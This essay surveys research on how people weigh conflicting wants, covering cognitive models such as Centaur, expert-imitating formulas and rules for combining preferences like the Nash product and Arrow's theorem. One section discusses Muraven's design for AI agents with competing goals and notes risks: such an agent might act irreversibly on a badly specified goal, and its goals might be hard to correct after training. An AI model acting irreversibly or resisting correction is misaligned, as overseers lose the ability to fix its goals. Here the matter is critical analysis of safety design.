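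The study challenged a theory by the psychologist Joshua Greene. In his theory, people feel an emotional prohibition against harming bystanders and separately reason about how many lives are at stake, but the mind cannot weigh one against the other. Greene responded that his theory does not deny that people can compromise. In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answer that the theory still cannot explain why the compromises were so consistent.

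Guzmán and colleagues argue that conscious reasoning cannot explain this either, because subjects would have to keep track of up to 435 comparisons between outcomes. That seems too strong, because a consistent set of answers can come from a rule that someone follows on purpose. For example, a subject who deliberately chose the halfway point whenever there was one would be consistent, apart from rounding, because the halfway point always maximises c multiplied by s. The subject would not need to remember anything. Subjects on average did not follow this rule, since they saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them.

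### Using large models to find short ones

Another way to find a short description is to start with a long one that predicts well. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) developed this method on data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people in more than 200 countries made roughly 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare. Psychologists did not know in advance which factors to include in a model, and with so much data, standard statistics favour a more complicated model even when it predicts only trivially better. The method uses a flexible model to identify which responses are predictable in principle. Researchers then check whether the ones a simple model gets wrong follow a rule that the simple model lacks.

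Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, made this possible for much smaller experiments. They took Llama, a 70-billion-parameter language model, and trained it further on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than specialised psychological models did in all but one comparison. On average, its score corresponds to giving about 64% probability to what a person actually did, against 57% for the specialised models. Centaur is too large to be a compact description itself, but Binz and colleagues used it to find one.

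Binz and colleagues chose an experiment in which people compared two products, each rated positively or negatively by four experts of differing reliability. A language model read the data and proposed that people choose the product with more positive ratings and break ties by following the most reliable expert. On a measure of error that also penalises extra parameters, this rule scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5. In each response that only Centaur predicted well, the person had chosen a product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. Binz and colleagues therefore replaced the rule with a weighted average of counting the ratings and following the best expert. The new rule scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur, and fits in a couple of lines.

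Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) automated more of the search in *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*. They used a language model to design experiments for which two theories made different predictions, judge which theory did better, and rewrite the one that did worse. Centaur simulated the human participants. This time the products had scores on up to five cues, such as ratings, and the cues differed in validity, which is how reliably a cue indicates the better product.

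After 25 rounds, the better of the two surviving theories was that people check the cues in order of validity and decide on the first one where the difference stands out enough. If none does, they add up all the differences, weighted by validity. On ten experiments with real people, the theory's predictions of how often they would choose each product were typically off by about 14 percentage points. The error was 33 points for a rule that stops at the first cue on which the products differ, and 40 points for counting the cues on which each product is better, a method that Walasek and Brown think people can use when several values matter. Theories that the same system found using human participants had errors of about 13 points, but it had derived them from these same ten experiments.

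Some searches look for simplicity directly. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to find programs that reproduce how people and language models play a repeated game. The researchers studied the simplest programs that fitted well, rather than the best-fitting ones, as hypotheses about how players decide. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) adds some of the checks that human modellers usually make.

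Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, studied how much information about the past a model needs to predict the next choice. Their networks store this information in a few numbers, which they update after each choice. In tasks where animals learned which action brought a reward, networks with one to four of these numbers outperformed more than 30 earlier models and did as well as larger networks. In three more complicated tasks with people, networks with 5 to 20 numbers predicted best. A network that stores only a few numbers can still require a long description. One that stores one or two has 40 to 80 fixed parameters that determine how it updates them, while the earlier models had 2 to 10 parameters.

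### Centaur's critics

A model can predict each choice well from the previous ones and still behave unlike a person when it runs on its own. For example, a program that predicts Ruth will do tonight whatever she did last night would be right on most evenings. But if it ran on its own, its simulated Ruth would keep visiting her father's flat after he had moved out.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found this kind of failure in Centaur. In one task, the better of two options became the worse one halfway through. Compared with artificial choices from a learning model, Centaur adapted only weakly when it had to respond to its own earlier choices, and in some runs it never switched. In a second task, which used human data, people explored more when they had more choices left, but Centaur did not. This conflicts with Binz and colleagues' earlier report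 that, in the same experiment, Centaur earned about as much as people did and explored to a similar degree.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, changed the instructions in the four tasks that Centaur predicted best. When they removed the instructions, or replaced them with an instruction to always answer J, Centaur still predicted people's actual choices better than the specialised models. When they removed everything except the sequence of past answers, it still did better in two of the four tasks. Its predictions were less accurate than with the original text, so it was using some of the missing information, but much of its success seems to come from statistical patterns in the answers.

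*Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism. Science (2025) reported that other critics noted that Centaur can recall far more digits than people can. These are good reasons not to treat Centaur as a copy of the mind, but they matter less for the short rules found with its help, because researchers tested those rules on human choices. If Centaur had misled the search, the rules should have predicted those choices badly.

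### From the laboratory to Ruth

People in the product experiments had a clear question, which of two products was better, and every cue helped them answer it. Walasek and Brown could say that these people were trading off features within a single covering value, which they never denied was possible. The experiments also settled how much each cue should count. The experimenter supplied the validity of every cue to Jagadish and colleagues' theories, so the search only had to find how people use those weights. The studies show that a rule can be short once someone has fixed the considerations and supplied the weights, but no experimenter can tell Ruth how reliably an interesting job points to the better life.

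The war dilemma comes closer, because it sets one moral want against another. But it gives exact numbers of deaths, and *The Influence of Spatial Distance and Trade-Off Salience on Ethical Decision-Making* points out that real dilemmas rarely present such a clear exchange. According to the same study, people generally avoid making trade-offs once they see a decision as a moral one. *Robots in the moral loop* adds that framing, time pressure and the institution people work in can change their judgements. A description of Ruth's weighing might need a term for each of these influences and a way to recognise when they apply.

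In a typical gambling experiment, people choose between $27 for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of $25 and a 10% chance of $92. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) notes that earlier neural networks needed such choices expressed as numbers, while a language model can read them in ordinary words. This removes one obstacle, since Ruth could describe her situation to such a model in a few paragraphs. But she would have to decide what to include, and she might leave out the fact that matters most to her.

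Results for a population are also hard to apply to one person. The GARP results hold for most subjects individually, but the fitted weights describe an imaginary average subject. If half the subjects had spared every civilian and the other half had saved every soldier, the average would have been a compromise that nobody chose. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that their data include little information about individual differences, such as age and personality.

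Learning one person's rule from her own choices requires many choices. Ji-An and colleagues needed 500 to 3,000 from each animal before their networks outperformed the earlier models. In one task, they reduced this to 350 by first training a large network on many animals. Ruth's decision about the job is a single bit, so no rule can describe it more briefly than "she stayed". A researcher could include her smaller choices, such as the evenings when she cancelled dinner with friends to visit him, but would then be assuming that she weighs a change of career in the same way as a dinner.

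The evidence that large models can predict people in new situations is mixed. Centaur predicted people well when researchers changed the story in a familiar task from spaceships to magic carpets, and when they added a third option to a two-option task. It also predicted answers to logic problems better than Llama did, although its training had included no such problems. But Namazova and colleagues found that in a card-sorting test outside its training, Centaur made far more errors than people do and predicted their choices less well than a specialised model did. Jagadish and colleagues recommend going back to human participants when an experiment differs too much from Centaur's training data.

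Short rules have the same problem. Two of them might fit every choice Ruth has made so far but give different predictions about the job, and the shorter one isn't necessarily right.

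## Whether the untidiness does useful work

Psychologists have found short rules for how people choose, and they treat whatever the rules don't predict as noise. Some of Ruth's unpredictability probably is noise, such as a different answer after sleeping badly. But she also breaks off one pursuit for another, tires of things she was keen on, and looks for new ways to get what she wants. If these habits protect her from something, following a tidy rule that left them out would make her worse off.

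### Muraven's case for conflict

Muraven wants artificial agents to have independent, competing goals, as people do, because he thinks this keeps people stable. On his account, a person selects one goal and temporarily suppresses the others. She switches when she has satisfied the goal, when her progress is blocked or too slow, or when something around her signals a more important one. Even if none of these happens, *fatigue* makes the other goals harder to suppress the longer she ignores them. *Habituation* works more slowly. An activity loses its effect as she repeats it, so she looks for new ways to meet the same goal.

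Muraven expects that this would lead the agent to eventually abandon any obsession, and that a mistake in specifying one goal would do less harm because the others would still compete with it. His January 2017 paper, *Designing a Safe Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Agent based on Human Self-Regulation*, describes the result as an unstable equilibrium in which no goal becomes dominant.

A toy rule shows how this could work. Suppose that each evening Ruth's want to see her father grows by 5 points and her want to see her friends grows by 2. She acts on the stronger want, which then drops to zero. She will visit her father two evenings in a row, see her friends on the third, and then start again. If an engineer copied the rule but mistakenly typed 9 instead of 5, the copy would still send her to her friends every fifth evening, whereas a machine whose only goal was for her to visit her father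 would never send her to them.

Muraven argues for these benefits but does not test them. His main evidence is that people work this way and manage well enough. He admits that such an agent would be easily distracted, might give up too soon, and could waste effort by undoing its progress on one goal while pursuing another. He does not discuss the risk that an agent whose goals take turns will also act on a badly specified goal, and one turn may be enough to do something irreversible.

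He also expects that changing or removing a goal after training would probably make the whole system fail. Competition between goals might therefore weaken the effects of a bad goal but make that goal very hard to correct. He would allow some ethical goals to override everything else, but nothing would then limit those goals. He acknowledges that a machine trained too strongly never to hurt anyone might be unable to give an injection.

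Tiredness also has drawbacks. *Cognitive Fatigue Destabilizes Economic Decision Making Preferences and Strategies* found that mentally tired people varied more in how much risk they accepted and how they chose, and suggested that they might regret their choices once rested. Muraven has a somewhat different fatigue in mind, which pushes a person towards the goals she has neglected, whereas a general increase in variability doesn't push her towards any particular goal.

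Taking turns also requires a choice that comes up repeatedly. Ruth can divide her evenings between her father and her friends, but she can't live in both cities on alternate days. So any protection she gets from switching in ordinary life is much weaker when she decides about the job.

### Separate drives in a learning machine

Simulations provide a partial test of Muraven's idea. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) put a simulated animal on a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place. The animal's internal level of each resource started at 0.5 and fell slightly with every step, and the animal had to keep all four levels near 5. It could see only a 3-by-3 block of squares and had 30,000 steps to learn.

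One version of the animal had a single neural network, rewarded for reducing the animal's overall distance from its setpoints. The other had four smaller networks, each rewarded for keeping one level near its setpoint. Each of the four rated every possible move, and the animal usually made the move with the highest total rating. The two versions had about the same number of adjustable parameters.

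Learning programs usually have to make random moves at first, or they may settle for the first tolerable strategy they find. The single network improved as Dulberg and colleagues gave it a longer period of random moves. With almost no random moves, the four networks did at least as well as the best single networks. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each network took the others to places they would not have chosen. Ruth may have learned in the same way if she first visited her father out of duty and then found that she enjoyed his company.

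In another test, Dulberg and colleagues fixed one level at 20 halfway through training. The four networks kept the other three levels steady, but the single network lost control of them and did not clearly recover. The formula for the combined reward may explain part of this. It defined distance as

D = √(Σ|5 − h|⁴)

where h is the level of each resource. Suppose three levels are each 1 unit off and the fourth is on target. Correcting one of the three reduces D from 1.73 to 1.41, a reward of 0.32. If the fourth level is stuck at 20, the same correction earns only about 0.002, because the huge fixed error swamps everything else under the square root. A combined reward that simply added up the four squared errors would not have this problem. The test therefore shows a weakness in one way of combining needs, and perhaps not in combining them as such.

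A larger follow-up, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), compared the two designs in various environments. Agents with separate drives again explored without outside prompting, coped better with change, and still maintained their levels well as the number of needs increased. The paper attributes the last two advantages to exploration and more efficient representation.

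These results support Muraven's view that separate goals can be useful, although none of the simulated animals had the fatigue or habituation he describes. They give much less support to the view that the weighing must be untidy. In the 2022 experiment, simple addition settled conflicts among the four networks. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that a more complex arbitrator, which adjusted the weight of each drive as circumstances changed, might do better.

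*Cognition-inspired homeostasis can balance conflicting needs in robots* (2018) also tested an explicit component for handling conflicts, in a physical robot that had to both charge itself and cool down. The robot failed in 1 of 13 runs with the component, while a version that relied on simple thresholds failed in 6 of 13. The sample is small, but the explicit procedure seems to have helped.

### When the weighing breaks down

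Brain injuries can also help show what the weighing process contributes. In 1985 Eslinger and Damasio described a patient, EVR, who would drive along a single street for hours trying to decide on a restaurant. He had damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe, which includes the region that many neuroscientists associate with a common scale for comparing wants.

Patients with this damage can also persist with bad choices. *Decision making in frontotemporal dementia* describes a gambling task that Bechara and colleagues developed in 1994, in which patients kept choosing badly despite repeated losses. The experimenters then reversed the order, so that punishments came immediately and rewards later. Healthy people learned to prefer the better decks of cards, but the patients still did not. They seem to have been insensitive to later consequences, good or bad.

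In *Selective impairment of goal-directed decision-making*, patients ate a food until they had had enough. Their ratings of the food were normal, so they could judge what it was now worth to them, yet they kept choosing the action that produced more of it.

It is less clear whether such patients still have consistent preferences. In *Ventromedial Frontal Lobe Damage Disrupts Value Maximization in Humans*, Camille, Griffiths and colleagues (2011) found that these patients were more likely to fail GARP, the test of whether any utility function could have produced a set of choices. But a person can fail it either because she has no consistent ranking or because her ranking varies from moment to moment.

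Suppose someone chooses A over B 60% of the time, B over C 60% of the time, and A over C 55% of the time. She has a mild preference for A over B over C. But if she makes each choice once, and the choices are independent, there is a 25% chance that they will form a circle. Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, therefore used a test that allows for variation. It asks whether a person who draws a ranking at random each time, always from consistent rankings, could have produced the observed percentages. For any three options, this requires

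P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

The person above scores 0.65 and passes. If she chose C over A 90% of the time, she would score 1.1 and fail.

Yu and colleagues asked 13 patients with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe to choose between artworks, brands of chocolate and gambles, repeating each pair 15 times. Every patient passed the test for consistent preferences in all three categories, while several healthy people failed, mostly with gambles. In a separate set of choices, each made only once, about 9.9% of the patients' choices were circular, compared with 5.7% of healthy people's. Yu and colleagues also fitted a model of evidence accumulation to the repeated choices and found more noise in the patients' decisions. They conclude that the damage makes preferences unstable without making them inconsistent. People with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobe made almost as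 many circular choices, so this effect may not be specific to the ventromedial region.

The impairment may also be milder than EVR's case suggests. *Economic and social values in the brain* reports that the inconsistency is small where it appears at all, and that patients can still make decisions readily. Pelletier and Fellows (2019), in *A Critical Role for Human Ventromedial Frontal Lobe in Value Comparison*, point to evidence that the region contributes to some specific way of inferring or comparing values, rather than to combining attributes in general. Damage to the region sometimes even improves decisions. Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making*, had people learn which of two options was more likely to win and then bet on the outcome. Healthy people let their previous bet influence the next one, and patients with damage in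 this area showed less of this bias.

None of this shows that untidiness is useful. The injuries mostly made choices less steady, and a written rule can easily provide steadiness. With a rule, EVR would have chosen a restaurant in seconds. The other failures suggest that the rule would need to account for factors such as later consequences and how much of something a person has already had.

### Formulas that outperform their models

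Psychologists have also compared experts with formulas that imitate them. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, used the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients using 861 personality profiles, each consisting of scores on 11 scales. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weights on the 11 scores that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings, without using the patients' diagnoses. He then compared both the formula's ratings and the psychologist's with the diagnoses.

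Eighty-six percent of the formulas were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated. The average correlation with the diagnoses was 0.31 for the formulas and 0.28 for the psychologists, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The advantage is small but fairly robust. When Goldberg fitted each formula to a tenth of the profiles and tested it on the rest, 72% of the formulas were still more accurate.

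An equation explains how a copy can beat the original:

formula's accuracy = G × R_e

judge's accuracy = G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

R_e is how well the best possible weights predict the diagnosis. G is how closely the judge's formula agrees with the formula that uses those weights, and R_s is how closely the judge follows his own formula. C is positive if his departures from it tend to be in the right direction.

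For the average psychologist, G was 0.68 and R_e was 0.46, and their product is the formula's accuracy, 0.31. R_s was 0.77, so departing from the formula reduced the first part of the judge's accuracy to 0.24, a loss of 0.07. But C was 0.08, which added back about 0.05. So the untidy part of these judgements did contain some information, but it added less accuracy than it took away.

When Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists, much of their individual noise cancelled out. The loss fell to about 0.04, while the gain stayed at about 0.05. The averaged ratings scored 0.35, slightly better than the 0.33 scored by their own formula. Goldberg concluded that pooling judges may generally work better than modelling them, though it requires every judge to rate every case.

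In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) asked whether the formulas needed the experts' weights at all. He and Bernard Corrigan had tried weights of random size, though a better score always counted in a candidate's favour. They had also tried equal weights. The table gives the average correlation with the correct answer.

| Task | Judges | Formulas imitating judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
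|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Student grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Student grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Artificial values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Random weights did about as well as the experts' own, and equal weights did better. The experts' weights seem to have contained little knowledge beyond whether each consideration counted for or against. The rest of the performance came from applying the weights consistently.

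People still had to choose the considerations. Dawes describes doctors who examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer. The doctors' overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients lived, but a statistical model that combined the features they had recorded did. Dawes thinks people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find.

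In one apparent exception, bank loan officers predicting which firms would go bankrupt were right 74% of the time, against 72% for the formulas that imitated them. But when Goldberg rescaled the badly skewed financial data, most of the formulas beat the officers.

These formulas still reproduce a judge's consistent mistakes, as Cronbach and Gleser warned in a passage that Goldberg quotes.

### Better by what standard

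In these contests an outside fact, such as the patient's diagnosis or the student's grade, eventually showed who was right. Goldberg intended his method for cases where such facts are unavailable, but he could test it only where they were available, and he assumed that the result would carry over. Even in his example of a suicide prevention centre, there is a fact about whether each caller later attempts suicide, though the psychologist may never learn it. It is hard to say what the corresponding fact would be for Ruth.

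One substitute is consistency. *Cognitive Fatigue Destabilizes Economic Decision Making Preferences and Strategies* suggests that a choice can be judged simply by whether the person would make it again, given the same options. But a rule that always picked the job nearest the sea would pass this test, so consistency is worth having only if the choice Ruth repeats is a good one.

Another is her own later verdict. Dawes shows that such verdicts can be quite predictable. In one study, a formula that subtracted how often couples argued from how often they made love correlated at 0.40 with how happy they said they were. In another the correlation was 0.81, possibly because those couples rated their happiness after keeping count. One participant decided to divorce when she noticed that she argued more often than she made love, so measurements meant to predict her judgement helped to change it.

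When people later judge a decision, they also have only the outcome of the option they chose to go on. Dawes gives the example of admissions officers who feel vindicated when a student they chose does well, though the programme itself deserves much of the credit. If Ruth stays and her father thrives, she may decide she was right without ever learning what the city would have been like.

A researcher could instead measure several outcomes, such as Ruth's income and her father's health, but somebody would then have to decide how to combine them, which was Ruth's original problem. Dawes found that different weights usually produce similar rankings, so equal weights might be good enough, provided that the considerations are not negatively related. If X and Y are unrelated and measured on the same scale, for example, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. If X and Y have a correlation of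 −0.8, the correlation between the two sums falls to zero. Considerations are often negatively related in conflicts like Ruth's, because the jobs that offer the most interesting work may be the ones that would take her furthest from her father. Since weights matter most when wants conflict, the success of equal weights in predicting grades is little evidence that they would work for her.

Equal weights have settled a real conflict, although an unusually easy one, since one option suited both sides. In the 1970s the Denver police wanted a bullet that would better stop an attacker from firing back, while their opponents feared worse injuries. Dawes describes how Hammond and Adelman asked ballistics experts to rate bullets on stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman weighted the three equally. They found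 a bullet with more stopping power and less risk of injury than the one the police were using, and everyone accepted it.

That bullet would have scored higher than the old one under any positive weights. But for eight bullets, no alternative was better on both stopping power and harm, and the choice among them depended on the weights. The ratings for injury and for danger to bystanders were also almost identical, so equal weights in effect counted harm twice.

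### What a rule could keep

A stated rule could include several of the useful features fairly easily. The rule for Ruth's evenings already lets a neglected want grow stronger, and a small penalty for switching would stop her from setting off for her father's flat and turning back halfway. To model habituation, the rule could reduce the value of an activity each time she repeats it. It could also respond to events, such as another fall, although an engineer would have to decide which events matter. Muraven's example of a cue is a phone's chime, which can interrupt a writer for no good reason.

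Other features look like noise. If Ruth gives different answers to the same question depending on how tired she is or how a friend words it, a rule that ignored both would probably lose nothing she has reason to keep. But noise is easier to identify in the laboratory. Goldberg's psychologists saw only a profile on paper, so if one rated the same profile differently on another day, the difference must have come from the psychologist. If Ruth leans towards staying when asked on Monday and towards leaving when asked on Friday, she may be inconsistent, or she may be responding to a real change, such as her father having had a better week.

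The departures from the formula that made Goldberg's psychologists slightly more accurate are harder to classify. A rule could include whatever pattern the psychologists had noticed, but only after somebody identified it, as Binz and colleagues did when they corrected the rule for choosing products. Until then, replacing the judge with the formula discards the pattern along with the noise. Averaging judgments keeps more of the pattern. Ruth could try something similar by judging the same offer on several days, although this would not cancel a mistake she makes every time.

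## Explicit rules for combining wants

Ruth could follow a rule instead of trying to reproduce her own judgement. Economists and philosophers have proposed many rules, mostly for combining the preferences of different people, but the same formulas work when each want takes the place of a person.

Suppose the distant firm also offers her a duller version of the job, which she could do from home half the week. She scores each of her three options from 0 to 10 on how well it would satisfy each of three wants.

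| Option | Income | Parent | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 10 | 1 | 8 |
| Stay | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| Remote | 4 | 4 | 4 |

### Sums, products, minimums and votes

A *weighted sum* multiplies each score by the weight of that want and adds the results. With equal weights, City gets 19 points, Stay 17 and Remote 12. A high score can make up for a low one, so City wins even though it does almost nothing for her father.

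The *Nash product* multiplies the scores together. The mathematician John Nash proposed it in 1950 for two people bargaining. City gets 80, Stay 135 and Remote 64, so Stay wins. Low scores matter more than in a sum, because raising a score from 1 to 2 doubles the product, while raising one from 9 to 10 adds only 11%.

*Maximin* ranks each option by its lowest score. These are 1 for City, 3 for Stay and 4 for Remote, so Remote wins. Remote would still win if City scored 10, 3 and 10.

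Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, wanted to give priority to the worst-served objective without ignoring the others. One of their rules converts each score x before adding:

f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above 0, and 1 − e^(−x) otherwise

Each further gain adds less than the one before, while each further loss subtracts more. If all the scores are positive, this rule gives the same ranking as adding 1 to every score and taking the Nash product, so Ruth would stay. But the rule also needs a point at which losses begin. If Ruth subtracts 5 from every score, so that anything below 5 is a loss, Stay narrowly beats Remote, but if she subtracts 6, Remote narrowly wins.

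Another compromise is to set a *threshold*. Ruth could take the best-paid option that scores at least 4 for her father, which is Remote. She would choose Stay with a threshold of 5 and City with a threshold of 1.

Finally, Ruth could hold a *vote among her wants*. She ranks the options separately by each want, and one option beats another if it ranks higher on most of them. City beats both Stay and Remote on income and interest, so it wins. The vote doesn't measure how much better City is, and its result depends on how she divides up her wants, as with the counting of values that Walasek and Brown describe.

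### Changing the scale

Ruth chose a scale of 0 to 10 for convenience. If she doubles every score for her father, the sums become 20 for City, 26 for Stay and 16 for Remote, so Stay now has the highest total. Doubling the scores has the same effect as giving that want twice the weight, and any weight above 1.25 would change the result. The product and maximin still give the same results as before, but other changes of scale affect them.

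| Rule | Original scores | Parent scores doubled | Parent scores halved | 1 added to parent scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | City | Stay | City | City |
| Nash product | Stay | Stay | Stay | City |
| Maximin | Remote | Remote | Stay | Remote |
| Majority vote | City | City | City | City |

Multiplying one want's scores by 2 doubles all three products, so their order stays the same. Adding 1 to those scores doubles the product for City but raises the product for Stay by only a ninth. The Nash product therefore doesn't require the wants to share a unit, but it requires a meaningful zero for each. Nash measured each person's gain from what they would get if the talks failed. If Ruth makes no decision, she keeps her current job, so by analogy she should measure gains from there. Neither City nor Remote is better than that job for all three wants, so neither qualifies as a bargain, and she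 stays by default.

Maximin requires comparing levels across wants. It rules out Stay because Stay's 3 for income is lower than Remote's 4s, but that comparison is meaningful only if a 3 for income is worse than a 4 for her father.

Smith and colleagues tested how scaling affects such rules in simple simulated worlds. Their agents received a reward for completing a task and a separate penalty for side effects. The researchers ran nine versions of each world, multiplying either the reward or the penalty by factors from 0.01 to 100. In one world, agents delivered bottles and could break some on the way. There, the softened rule beat an earlier threshold rule during training in seven of the nine versions. But when the penalty was 100 times larger, the softened rule's average score fell from 5.57 to −4.33, while the threshold rule's fell from 2.55 to −0.21. After training, the two rules performed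 almost equally well.

Smith and colleagues needed a rule of their own to judge which rule did better. They used a weighted sum in which one unit of side effects counted as much as 10 to 50 units of task reward, depending on the world, and they acknowledge that this weighting is arbitrary.

### Harsanyi's argument for the sum

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that seems to favour the weighted sum. He assumed that each person, and society as a whole, values a gamble by its expected utility, which is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. He also assumed that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. It follows that society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant.

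Suppose one option scores 9 for work and 1 for Ruth's father, a second scores 1 and 9, and a third scores 5 and 5. Tossing a coin between the first two gives each want an average of 5, the same as the third option. So by Harsanyi's last condition, Ruth must be indifferent between the coin toss and the third option. Adding the scores meets this condition, because the total is 10 in both cases. Multiplying them gives 25 for the third option but only 9 for the coin toss, however it lands. If she multiplies the averages instead, the coin toss also scores 25, but under expected utility theory a gamble can't score higher than its best possible outcome, which here is 9.

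Ruth could reasonably reject the condition. She might prefer a balanced life to a coin toss that is certain to leave one of her wants almost entirely unsatisfied, and the theorem gives her no reason to change her mind.

If Ruth accepts the conditions, she still has to find the weights. Expected utility theory measures each want by the gambles she would accept if she cared about nothing else. Thinking only of her father, she might find Remote exactly as good as a gamble with a 3/8 chance of Stay and a 5/8 chance of City. Scores of 4 for Remote, 9 for Stay and 1 for City fit this answer, because 3/8 × 9 + 5/8 × 1 = 4. But scores of 8, 18 and 2 fit it equally well. Ruth can't learn from such gambles whether to double the scores, and the choice between City and Stay depends on whether she does.

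Mononen notes in *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that critics have objected to Harsanyi's theorem because nobody can separate the weights from the utilities they multiply. The economist Amartya Sen, quoted in Mongin (1994), asked for a theorem that determines the weights independently of the utilities. Mononen shows that both can often be identified if people depart from expected utility theory, but that departure would give up one of the assumptions that led to Harsanyi's sum.

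*Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* explains that Harsanyi's theorem calls for adding up certain numbers, but it is unclear why those numbers matter unless they measure well-being. The philosopher John Broome called this the standard objection to Harsanyi's case for utilitarianism. Ruth's scores for her father would show which risks she would take for him, which may differ from how much his care matters to her.

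### Arrow's theorem inside one person

Voting among wants avoids the problem of units because it uses only rankings. But suppose the firm raises the pay for the remote job until it scores 8 for income, while high rents reduce City's income score to 6. Ruth's rankings are now:

- Income: Remote, City, Stay
- Parent: Stay, Remote, City
- Interest: City, Stay, Remote

City beats Stay on income and interest. Stay beats Remote on parent and interest. Remote beats City on income and parent. Each option loses to one of the others, so the vote has no overall winner. If Ruth compares City with Stay first and then the winner with Remote, she ends up with Remote, but if she starts with Stay and Remote, she ends up with City.

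The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this problem is not peculiar to majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions for a procedure that combines rankings. Applied to wants, they are:

- The procedure works for every possible set of rankings.
- It always produces an overall ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
- If one option is better than another for every want, it ranks higher overall.
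- No want determines the overall order of every pair of options that it ranks one above the other.
- The overall order of two options depends only on how each want ranks those two.

No procedure meets all five conditions when there are at least three options. The *Borda count*, which gives an option 3 points for each first place, 2 for each second and 1 for each third, violates the last condition. With Ruth's original scores, City gets 7 points and Stay gets 6. If Remote paid less than her current job, Stay would move up to second place on income and tie with City at 7 points, although nothing about City or Stay had changed.

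Letting one want decide breaks the fourth condition. Letting one person decide would be objectionable in a society, but Ruth might sincerely believe that her duty to her father comes before everything else, and Arrow's theorem gives no reason to think she is wrong.

The mathematician Kenneth May applied the theorem to individuals and tested whether their preferences formed circles. He asked 62 college students to choose between three hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. The first partner was the most intelligent, the second the best-looking and the third the richest, and each was better than one of the others on two of these three qualities. Seventeen students chose in a circle. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (May, 1954), he argued that we should expect circles when people judge options by many criteria.

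Students who answered at random would also have chosen in a circle about a quarter of the time, but their circles would have gone in both directions. All 17 actual circles went in the direction that a vote among the three qualities predicts. Some students probably did count qualities. But most did not choose in a circle, and May did not let students say that two partners were equally attractive.

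Carelessness can also lead people to rank options in a circle, with A above B, B above C, and C above A. In 1957 the sociologist Arnold Rose reported a test in which 74 students compared every pair of crimes from a list of 13 and judged which was more serious. Only three students avoided circles, but more than 90% of the circles did not recur when the students repeated the test two months later. The students were judging by a single standard, so the test does not show that people choose consistently when their standards conflict.

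Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries that might produce circles for a different reason. Suppose one lottery pays £2, £4 or £9 with equal chances, a second pays £1, £6 or £8, and a third pays £3, £5 or £7. The first pays more than the second five times out of nine, the second pays more than the third five times out of nine, and the third pays more than the first five times out of nine. Anyone who always chose whichever of two lotteries was more likely to pay more would therefore go in a circle. Butler and Pogrebna found that a circle can be the most common pattern of choice for such lotteries, even after they considered whether noise could explain it.

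The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that Arrow's theorem does not apply when a person weighs moral values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she pointed out that voters can change their minds but a moral value gives only one ranking of a given set of options, so there is no reason to require a procedure that works for every possible set of rankings. Her reply is less convincing for wants in general. Ruth might rank the same jobs differently next year by how interesting they are, and someone who writes a rule for many people cannot know their rankings in advance.

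### Comparing the strength of wants

A better reply is that Arrow's procedures ignore how strong each want is. In the example with the circle, adding the scores ranks Stay first with 17, Remote second with 16 and City third with 15. But doubling the income scores would put Remote first with 24. Sen showed that measuring the strength of each person's preferences is not enough to escape Arrow's result, because the strengths must also be comparable between people. If Ruth could compare the strengths of her different wants, the theorem would no longer be an obstacle for her. A common scale in the brain might make this comparison possible, although Walasek and Brown deny that there is one.

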